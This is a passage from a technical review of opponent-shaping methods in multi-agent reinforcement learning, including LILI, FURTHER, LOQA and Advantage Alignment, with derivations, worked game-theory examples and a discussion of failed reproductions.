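Zheng and colleagues used the total derivative within a single agent, with the policy as leader and its critic as follower. The policy's gradient then includes how the critic will adapt to the new policy, which partly removes the assumption that the critic is fixed. In simulated control tasks, the modified algorithms did at least as well as the originals. The gain was clear for DDPG and smaller for soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that also rewards randomness.

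The same idea could restore some of the credit that OffPA2 loses. The target for agent 2's critic contains agent 1's action in the next state. If agent 1 differentiated through the training of that critic, its gradient would include how its reply in the next round changes agent 2's incentive now. From a random start in the prisoner's dilemma, this one-round effect moves full LOLA towards tit-for-tat. Zheng and colleagues did not test this use of the idea because they studied only single agents.

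### Learning how an opponent changes between episodes

An agent can also learn from experience how its opponent responds, without a critic for the opponent. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, do this with a method called LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent). They divide play into interactions of fixed length. During interaction $i$, the opponent follows a strategy that LILI summarises in a short vector $z^i$, the latent strategy. Between interactions the strategy changes according to

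$$z^{i+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid z^i, \tau^i),$$

where $\tau^i$ is the agent's record of states, actions and rewards in interaction $i$.

The agent never observes the opponent's latent strategy, $z$. An encoder predicts $z^{i+1}$ from $\tau^i$, and a decoder uses that prediction to reconstruct the next states and rewards in interaction $i+1$. The encoder therefore has to capture whatever about the opponent affects those states and rewards. The policy and the critic, $Q(s, a, z)$, take $z$ as an input and learn by soft actor-critic.

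The agent can influence its opponent without a shaping term. It maximises its discounted reward across interactions, so the value of its current behaviour includes the value of facing the strategy that the opponent adopts next. The opponent's strategy is part of the state, and the agent learns to change it through ordinary credit assignment. The method needs no mixed derivative, prediction length or opponent rewards.

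The replay buffer stores whole interactions, and each training step samples pairs of consecutive ones. The encoder turns the first interaction in each pair into a latent strategy, and the agent learns from the second. An old pair still shows how the opponent responds to a given experience, as long as the opponent's rule for changing stays the same. The latent strategies do not go out of date because the encoder recomputes them from the stored interactions.

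In one simulation, the agent chases a hidden target on a circle. The target moves one way if the agent ended the last interaction inside the circle and the other way if it ended outside. LILI learned to alternate between ending inside and outside, which trapped the target near the agent's starting point. A version that maximised only the current interaction's reward followed the target accurately but did not trap it.

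LILI's performance fell as the target's rule became harder to infer. Its final reward was −0.72 when the target responded only to the last interaction, −1.74 when the target responded to the majority of the last five, and −4.49 when it responded to the majority of the last eleven. Soft actor-critic without latent strategies scored about −5.2. LILI's results are averages over three runs.

Xie and colleagues also had two real robot arms play air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last moved. LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, compared with 44% for soft actor-critic. Blocking a shot on the left earned a bonus, and LILI induced the striker to aim left 41% of the time. Against the version of LILI without influence, the striker's shots were spread evenly over three directions. When a human expert took the shots, the version without influence blocked 29 of 40 and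 soft actor-critic blocked 18. The influencing policy was too brittle for play against people because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle.

These opponents switched between strategies by fixed rules, so the experiments do not show that LILI can shape learning opponents like those in OffPA2. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of predictable strategies may fail when the other agent uses reinforcement learning.

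### Valuing where the opponent ends up

Influencing a slow learner can require patience. If agent 1 immediately raises its effort to 2 in the effort game and agent 2 starts at zero, agent 1 loses in each of the first four rounds. Its total payoff becomes positive only in the ninth round. An agent that heavily discounts future payoffs would not accept these early losses.

Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replace the discounted return with the average reward per step over an unlimited future, $\rho$. Their method, FURTHER, treats the opponent's policy as part of the state and assumes that it changes after every step by some rule. The value of a state is then the total amount by which future rewards exceed or fall short of $\rho$, and the critic's target is

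$$y = r - \rho + v(s', z'),$$

where $z'$ is the agent's estimate of the opponent's updated policy. Temporary losses do not affect $\rho$. Only the behaviour that the opponent eventually settles into matters.

A calculation made for this reference compares horizons in the effort game. Agent 2 is a naive learner with step size 0.2. Agent 1 knows Agent 2's learning rule and chooses a constant effort that maximises the stated objective.

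| Agent 1's objective | Effort of both agents | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step anticipation, $\hat\eta = 0.2$ | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Discounted return, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1.29 | 1.74 | 0.83 |
| Discounted return, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| Average reward | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The average-reward agent makes the same choice as a Stackelberg leader, without having to compute agent 2's best response.

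FURTHER infers the opponent's policy from its actions. After every step, an encoder updates the latent estimate $z$ of this policy, and a decoder uses $z$ to predict the opponent's actions. A penalty discourages abrupt changes in $z$. The critic takes both agents' actions and $z$ as input, so the agent needs to observe the opponent's actions but not its rewards or parameters. FURTHER keeps two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to counter overestimation.

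Unlike LILI, FURTHER stores latent estimates in the replay buffer. Old estimates come from an earlier version of the encoder, so the same values may represent something different when the current critic trains on them. Kim and colleagues found that training on the most recent transition worked better than replay in their matrix games, so the results from those games provide little evidence about learning from old data.

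Kim and colleagues ran every experiment 20 times. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. The opponent learned by Q-learning and at first preferred the outcome that was worse for FURTHER. FURTHER kept making its own preferred choice, earning nothing until the opponent switched, and consistently reached its better outcome. A version with discounted returns often switched to the opponent's choice instead. It did worse than FURTHER at every discount factor tested, and its learning became unstable as $\gamma$ approached 1. Kim and colleagues call this version LILI, but it is FURTHER with a different critic target. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the average-reward objective but does not test the original LILI.

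In a simulated sumo match between four-legged robots, FURTHER won 60.6% of the time against the discounted version and 63.9% against a multi-agent soft actor-critic that doesn't account for the opponent's learning. A variant that tracks the average behaviour of neighbouring agents also beat its own discounted version in 25-against-25 battles.

Kim and colleagues calculated the best average reward an agent could get against a Q-learner in the prisoner's dilemma, though they did not train FURTHER on that game. The agent's long-term influence depends partly on how much the Q-learner explores. If the Q-learner never explores, some of its initial values limit the agent to −2 a round. If it keeps exploring often enough, the best achievable reward no longer depends on its initial values.

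FURTHER treats its own policy as fixed when it predicts the future, although it is still updating that policy. It also assumes that the way its opponent changes stays the same, which is doubtful when the opponent is also learning to influence others. People pose a similar problem. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) notes that most latent-strategy methods assume that the way people adapt stays the same over repeated encounters. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), a robot with a LILI-style model failed to trap a simulated human on the circle, while one that also modelled changes in how the human adapts succeeded. In a driving task, the LILI-style robot failed to keep the simulated human out of its lane and had more collisions.

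## Critic-based shaping that needs fresh trajectories

LILI and FURTHER learn how an opponent changes without seeing its rewards. LOQA and Advantage Alignment use those rewards to train a critic for the opponent, as OffPA2 does. They combine critics' values with scores from whole games rather than differentiating the opponent's critic with respect to actions. This combination gives an agent credit for its replies in later rounds, but it requires most of the data to come from the current policies.

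### An opponent that follows its Q-values

LOLA models the opponent's next learning step. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, model its policy instead. LOQA (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness) assumes that agent 2 chooses action $a_2$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\hat\pi_2(a_2 \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q_2(s, a_2)}{\sum_{b}\exp Q_2(s, b)},$$

where $Q_2(s, a_2)$ is agent 2's expected return averaged over agent 1's action. If agent 1 makes cooperation pay better for agent 2, this model predicts that agent 2 will cooperate more. It needs no prediction length, because it describes the behaviour that learning leads to and not a single step towards it.

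Agent 1 still has to find out how $Q_2$ depends on its own parameters. The critic does not take $\theta_1$ as an input, so software cannot differentiate it with respect to $\theta_1$. LOQA gets this dependence from the games themselves:

1. Play a batch of games with the current policies and train both agents' critics on it.
2. At each time $t$, add up agent 2's discounted rewards from then on. This total, $\hat Q_2$, is a one-sample estimate of the value of the action agent 2 took.
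3. Apply DiCE to the total, so that differentiating it produces the scores of agent 1's later actions.
4. Put $\hat Q_2$ into the softmax for the action agent 2 took. For its other actions, use the critic's values as constants.
5. Update agent 1 along

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t A_1^t\,\Big[\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_{\theta_1}(a_1^t \mid s^t) + \nabla_{\theta_1}\log\hat\pi_2(a_2^t \mid s^t)\Big].$$

Here $A_1^t$ is agent 1's advantage at time $t$, its expected return after the actions taken minus its average return in that state. The first log-probability gives the ordinary policy gradient, and the second shapes agent 2's behavior. When an action by agent 2 helps agent 1, the second term changes agent 1's later replies so that the same action gives agent 2 a higher return.

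The softmax is only a rough model of agent 2's policy. At the random start of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is worth exactly 1 more to agent 2 than cooperating, so the formula predicts that agent 2 cooperates 27% of the time, when it actually cooperates half the time. Differentiating the second log-probability gives $(1 - \hat\pi_2)\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\hat Q_2$, so an error in the predicted probability changes the size of the shaping term but not its sign. A more serious limitation, which Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge, is that LOQA cannot shape opponents that don't act on Q-values. It also requires discrete actions.

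### Results with LOQA

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a LOQA agent with one probability per state learned a policy similar to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU. Aghajohari and colleagues noticed that long training could make the policy worse. Once both agents always cooperated, the games contained almost no defections, and the agent became less likely to retaliate against one.

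The Coin Game experiments used ten training runs on a 3-by-3 grid. LOQA agents earned about 0.3 per step against each other, compared with 0.35 for agents that always cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, they lost 0.05 per step, about as little as POLA agents (0.03). LOQA's training time is two hours in the main text, compared with eight for POLA, but 15 minutes in the appendix. The discount factor and batch size also differ between the main text and the appendix.

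Larger grids are harder because an agent needs several moves to retaliate. With three runs per size, every LOQA run met the strictest performance threshold on grids up to 6 by 6, and two of three did at 7 by 7. No POLA or M-FOS run met it on any grid larger than 3 by 3. LOQA also reached each threshold at least ten times faster. The comparison somewhat favours LOQA, because Aghajohari and colleagues set the strictest threshold after seeing that LOQA reached higher returns. They also used the published settings of POLA and M-FOS on every grid, although the only change they made to LOQA's settings was a larger batch.

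In the Coin Game, LOQA keeps a buffer of past agents, which Aghajohari and colleagues call a replay buffer even though it stores no transitions. Every ten updates, the algorithm saves a copy of the current policy, up to 10,000 copies, and it plays new games against opponents drawn at random from the buffer. This makes the opponents more varied, and removing the buffer made the agents easier to exploit. The agent discards each batch of games after learning from it, so the buffer does not let it reuse old games.

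### Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues simplified LOQA until neither DiCE nor the softmax remained. Let agent 2's policy be proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_2)$, where $\beta$ says how strongly it prefers better actions. If one ignores the normalising sum, the shaping term at time $t$ becomes

$$\beta\, A_1^t\, \nabla_{\theta_1}Q_2(s^t, a_2^t).$$

Agent 1 affects this value through its later actions. Write $\psi_1^k$ for agent 1's score at time $k$, as before. The ordinary policy gradient theorem, applied to agent 2's return and agent 1's parameters, gives

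$$\nabla_{\theta_1}Q_2(s^t, a_2^t) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{k-t}A_2^k\,\psi_1^k.$$

Substituting this and collecting everything that multiplies agent 1's score at one time yields an ordinary policy gradient with a modified advantage:

$$A_1^{*t} = A_1^t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_1^k\Big)A_2^t.$$

The sum measures how much better than expected the game has gone for agent 1 so far. If it is positive, agent 1 becomes more likely to take actions that help agent 2, and if it is negative, actions that hurt agent 2.

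The discount factors in the published formula seem to come from a mistake in relabelling the time steps. Multiplying out the two expressions above gives every pair of times the weight $\gamma^t$, with no further discount on past advantages. Duque and colleagues report that an undiscounted sum, weighted by $1/(1+t)$, worked better in practice.

#### Credit for a reply, without second derivatives

Suppose again that agent 2 defects in round 3 and agent 1 retaliates in round 4. The defection gives agent 1 a negative advantage in round 3, and the retaliation gives agent 2 a negative advantage in round 4. The product of these advantages is positive, so agent 1 becomes more likely to retaliate. OffPA2's same-time shaping term does not include this cross-round product.

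LOLA's mixed derivative contains the same pairs of times, but it multiplies a score of agent 1 by an earlier score of agent 2. Advantage Alignment replaces the earlier score with a number, agent 1's advantage at that time, which leaves only one score to compute and also reduces noise. If the advantages and scores are independent with mean zero and variance one, the factor multiplying agent 2's advantage at step 100 has a variance of about 100, compared with 10,000 for the factor multiplying the reward in LOLA's estimator.

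The random start of the prisoner's dilemma, where OffPA2's exact shaping term was zero, shows the difference. The next table gives the gradient for agent 1's probability of cooperating, per visit to each state, calculated for this reference with exact critics and the undiscounted sum. Cooperating now raises agent 2's expected reward by 2, so the alignment term is $2\beta$ times agent 1's advantage in the previous round, because advantages from earlier rounds average to zero.

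| Previous round | Agent 1's advantage in it | Ordinary gradient | Alignment term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | +0.5 | −1 | +$\beta$ |
| CD | −1.5 | −1 | −3$\beta$ |
| DC | +1.5 | −1 | +3$\beta$ |
| DD | −0.5 | −1 | −$\beta$ |

The signs match those of LOLA's shaping term. When $\beta$ is above 1, agent 1 cooperates more after agent 2 cooperates and less after agent 2 defects, which moves it towards tit-for-tat.

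The sizes differ because agent 1's advantage also depends on its own previous action. An exact derivative would average over that action and give $+2\beta$ or $-2\beta$ in every state. The published derivation omits this average when it replaces a nested expectation with a single game.

Advantage Alignment has the opposite limitation to OffPA2. Its sum contains only earlier times, so it leaves out any influence between simultaneous actions. In the one-round effort game, where OffPA2's shaping term raised both agents' payoffs, an Advantage Alignment agent would learn exactly like a naive one.

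#### Two theorems that need care

Duque and colleagues present a theorem that LOLA is a form of Advantage Alignment. The proof appears to expand LOLA's look-ahead term instead of its shaping term, and it drops some pairs of times when it regroups the sums. LOLA does resemble Advantage Alignment, but the resemblance comes from the pairs in which agent 1 acts later, and this proof does not establish it.

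According to another theorem, the alignment term is zero at every Nash equilibrium, so the method, unlike LOLA, does not move agents away from one. This holds when neither agent randomises but seems to fail for mixed equilibria, as the game of Chicken shows. Each player gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. It is an equilibrium for both to swerve half the time, with an average payoff of 2 each. After a round in which both swerved, agent 1's past advantage is $3 - 2 = 1$, and swerving again gives agent 2 an average of 3 more than not swerving. The alignment term therefore pushes agent 1 to swerve more, although its ordinary gradient is zero. The proof uses advantages averaged over the other agent's action, whereas the update uses advantages for the pair of actions.

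### From negotiation to climate investment

In the prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues gave the agents a memory of the whole game. Over ten runs, the policies again resembled tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, the agents did about as well as LOQA agents after 30 minutes of training.

Advantage Alignment also works with continuous actions. Duque and colleagues tested it in a negotiation game where each agent names a number from 0 to 5 for every item, and the two numbers determine how they share it. Each item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. With one item of each kind, two agents who name 5 for both items get 3 each. If they both name 5 for the item they value more and 1 for the other, they get 4.33 each. If only one of them switches to naming 5 for both, that agent gets 4.67 and the other gets 2.67, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Agents trained with PPO learned to ask for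 everything, while Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation.

The largest test was Commons Harvest, in which seven agents pick apples from six bushes, and apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a strong exploiting agent scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and the best of the other methods scored 0.94. The 1.63 came from the best of ten training runs, so it does not show how reliably the method learns. The result also depended on $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.5, most agents ate apples as fast as they could. At 1, they guarded their own bushes, which gave the best score. At 2, they shared the apples most generously but were easy to exploit.

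Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation of 100 years of investment under climate risk. Five companies decide how much capital to spend on reducing the risk, and three investors decide which companies to fund. The game as published was hardly a social dilemma, because even very strong incentives to protect the climate barely changed the outcome. Duque and colleagues therefore made spending on mitigation 70 times as effective. Advantage Alignment then produced more total wealth than PPO, with or without those incentives. It brought the final climate risk down to 0.48, the lowest the simulation allows, and spent less on mitigation than the PPO agents did. With more than two companies and two investors, PPO trained on the sum of all agents' rewards no longer found good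 policies, while Advantage Alignment maintained its performance with up to ten agents.

They suggest that part of this success comes from errors in the critic. While the agents improve, their critics lag behind and underestimate future rewards, so the measured advantages are positive on average. This usually makes agent 1's accumulated advantage positive too, so the alignment term rewards it for helping the others regardless of what they have done. With a perfect critic, this bias would disappear. Some of the cooperation may therefore be unconditional generosity early in training rather than shaping. Errors in learned critics might similarly explain OffPA2's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But a bias towards summed rewards cannot be the whole explanation, since training on summed rewards failed in the larger games. Subtracting the average accumulated advantage before multiplying would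 show how much the bias contributes.

### Why isolated transitions are not enough

A replay buffer like OffPA2's returns single transitions in random order, and neither LOQA nor Advantage Alignment can compute its shaping term from a single transition. LOQA needs agent 2's rewards and agent 1's actions after the transition, and Advantage Alignment needs agent 1's advantages before it. One could store the accumulated advantage with each transition, but the stored value would reflect an old critic and old policies.

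Storing whole games solves only part of the problem, because a stored game shows how the agents used to respond to each other. The learner therefore has to reweight it by importance sampling. For a game of $T$ rounds with two agents, the weight is a product of $2T$ ratios of current to old action probabilities. Suppose each ratio is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability. The average weight is then 1, but a few games get very large weights and most get weights near zero. In a game of 50 rounds, 10,000 stored games would be about as informative as 200 fresh ones. With the 150 rounds of the OffPA2 experiment, they would be less informative than a single fresh game.

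As in OffPA2, critics that take both actions as inputs can still learn from single old transitions, so the difficulty is in the policy update. The PPO version of Advantage Alignment can make several updates with one batch. It uses a clipped ratio for agent 1's current action only, which is acceptable while the policies have barely changed. In the negotiation game, Duque and colleagues mixed in 5% stored games. Training was unstable and they had to select the best checkpoint, but they associate the instability with proposals close to the maximum of 5, not with the old data.

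### Second derivatives from old data

One can estimate LOLA's mixed derivative from old games, but the estimate will be either noisy or biased. Tang, Kozuno and colleagues (2021) worked this out in *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* for a single agent that learns how to learn, which also requires second derivatives of a return. They write an estimate of the current policy's value that uses only old data, then differentiate it twice.

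Let $\rho^t = \pi_\theta(a^t \mid s^t)/\pi_b(a^t \mid s^t)$, where $\pi_b$ is the policy that produced the data. The simplest estimate is

$$\hat V = \sum_t \gamma^t\Big(\prod_{k\le t}\rho^k\Big)\, r^t.$$

It is correct on average for every $\theta$, so under mild conditions its derivatives are too. Its variance grows with the number of ratios. A critic can reduce the noise. The "doubly robust" estimate starts from the critic's value and uses the ratios only to correct the critic's errors:

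$$\hat V(s^t) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s^t)\,Q(s^t, a) + \rho^t\big(r^t + \gamma\hat V(s^{t+1}) - Q(s^t, a^t)\big).$$

This remains correct on average even if the critic is wrong. When the data come from the current policy, differentiating the first estimate gives DiCE and differentiating the second gives *Loaded DiCE*. Tang and colleagues found that, even with a critic, long products of ratios left too much noise.

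Their alternative limits how many ratios appear together. It expands the value around that of the old policy:

$$V \approx V_b + \mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t(\rho^t - 1)\,Q_b^t + \mathbb{E}\sum_{k<t}\gamma^t(\rho^k - 1)(\rho^t - 1)\,Q_b^t,$$

where $V_b$ and $Q_b$ are values under the old policy. Stopping after the first sum gives less noise and more bias, and each further sum reverses the trade.

In shaping with two agents, each $\rho^t$ is the product of both agents' ratios. Differentiating the first sum once with respect to each agent's parameters gives only same-time credit, the kind OffPA2 keeps. The second sum adds the pairs in which one agent acts later than the other, so tit-for-tat requires keeping at least these two sums. Each term in the second sum requires two transitions from the same game, in order, but only two steps' worth of ratios, however long the game is.

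The remaining error is small only if the policies have changed little. The expansion is certain to converge only if the summed change in action probabilities stays below $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ in every state. At $\gamma = 0.96$ this limit is 0.042, so an agent with two actions could change each probability by about two percentage points. The expansion can still converge above this limit, but data collected when the opponent behaved quite differently would probably give a badly biased shaping term.

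### An attempt to reproduce the results

Lee and colleagues left two methods, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, out of their tournaments after reproduction checks failed. For each method, they set the criteria for success in advance and then tried to reproduce its tit-for-tat-like policy in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Method | Settings | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| LOQA | From the paper | 1 of 3 |
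| LOQA | From the released code | 0 of 3 |
| Advantage Alignment | Usual payoffs | 0 of 3 |
| Advantage Alignment | Payoffs raised by 1.5 | 0 of 3 |

The LOQA result is weak evidence because there were so few runs. A method that succeeds half the time has a 50% chance of succeeding at most once in three runs.

Six failures out of six are harder to dismiss, because a method that works 40% of the time would fail all six times in only 5% of cases. But Lee and colleagues could not test the original program. Duque and colleagues released no code for their prisoner's dilemma experiment and did not report its payoffs. Lee and colleagues first adapted the code released for other games. When that did not reproduce the result, they rebuilt the method on LOQA's code. A missing detail may explain the failures, and a problem in LOQA's code could have affected both methods.

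The checks also covered only the prisoner's dilemma, so they do not contradict the results in the Coin Game, Commons Harvest or InvestESG. But another group could not reliably obtain tit-for-tat from the published descriptions. In the same study, LOLA with exact gradients matched its published scores, and M-FOS passed its checks in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Shaping without differentiating a critic

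Other recent methods don't use the critic's derivatives. M-FOS treats a series of episodes as one long game, in which each move is a choice of policy for the next episode, so the agent's long-run reward includes the effects of the opponent's learning. DUOS applies the same principle to an update rule. Pairs of DUOS agents cooperated in 93.4% of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma, although DUOS exploited naive learners.

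COALA-PG, introduced in 2025, trains a sequence model that acts on its own history across many episodes. The paper attributes cooperation to mutual extortion. The best response to a naive learner is to shape it into cooperating and then take advantage of it. When two agents that have learned to do this meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more. This implies that agents should train against both naive learners and each other. Lee and colleagues also had to rebuild COALA-PG because its code was not released. Their version learned to shape naive learners but did not reproduce the training in a mixed group.

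In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed the separate naive learners. Their agents are sequence models that take the full history of the current 100-round game as input. Each agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a random fixed policy with a memory of one round. Agents get no label for the kind of opponent they face, so they have to infer it during the game and adapt.

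Over ten runs, agents trained in this way learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. When Weis and colleagues told them who their opponent was, or removed the fixed policies, they ended in mutual defection. Further experiments traced the cause:

- An agent trained only against the fixed policies learned to find the best response to each one within a game.
- A new agent trained against that adaptive agent learned to extort it.
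- Two extorting agents trained against each other moved towards cooperation.

Adapting within a game thus takes the place of the naive learner's updates, and slower training teaches the agents to shape this adaptation.

The experiments used small networks and one game. Weis and colleagues expect the approach to suit large language models, which already train on varied data and adapt to their input. Garcia Segura and colleagues have tried a related approach with language models, in which the shaping agent learns over a period spanning several of its opponent's updates.

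One of the two training methods that Weis and colleagues used also learns from old games. It trains a sequence model on all the games collected so far to predict actions, observations and rewards. It then estimates the value of each possible action by simulating the rest of the game with that model. This needs neither importance weights nor a critic's derivatives. But the stored games come from earlier versions of the opponent as well as the current one, so the simulated opponent may reply in ways the real one no longer does.
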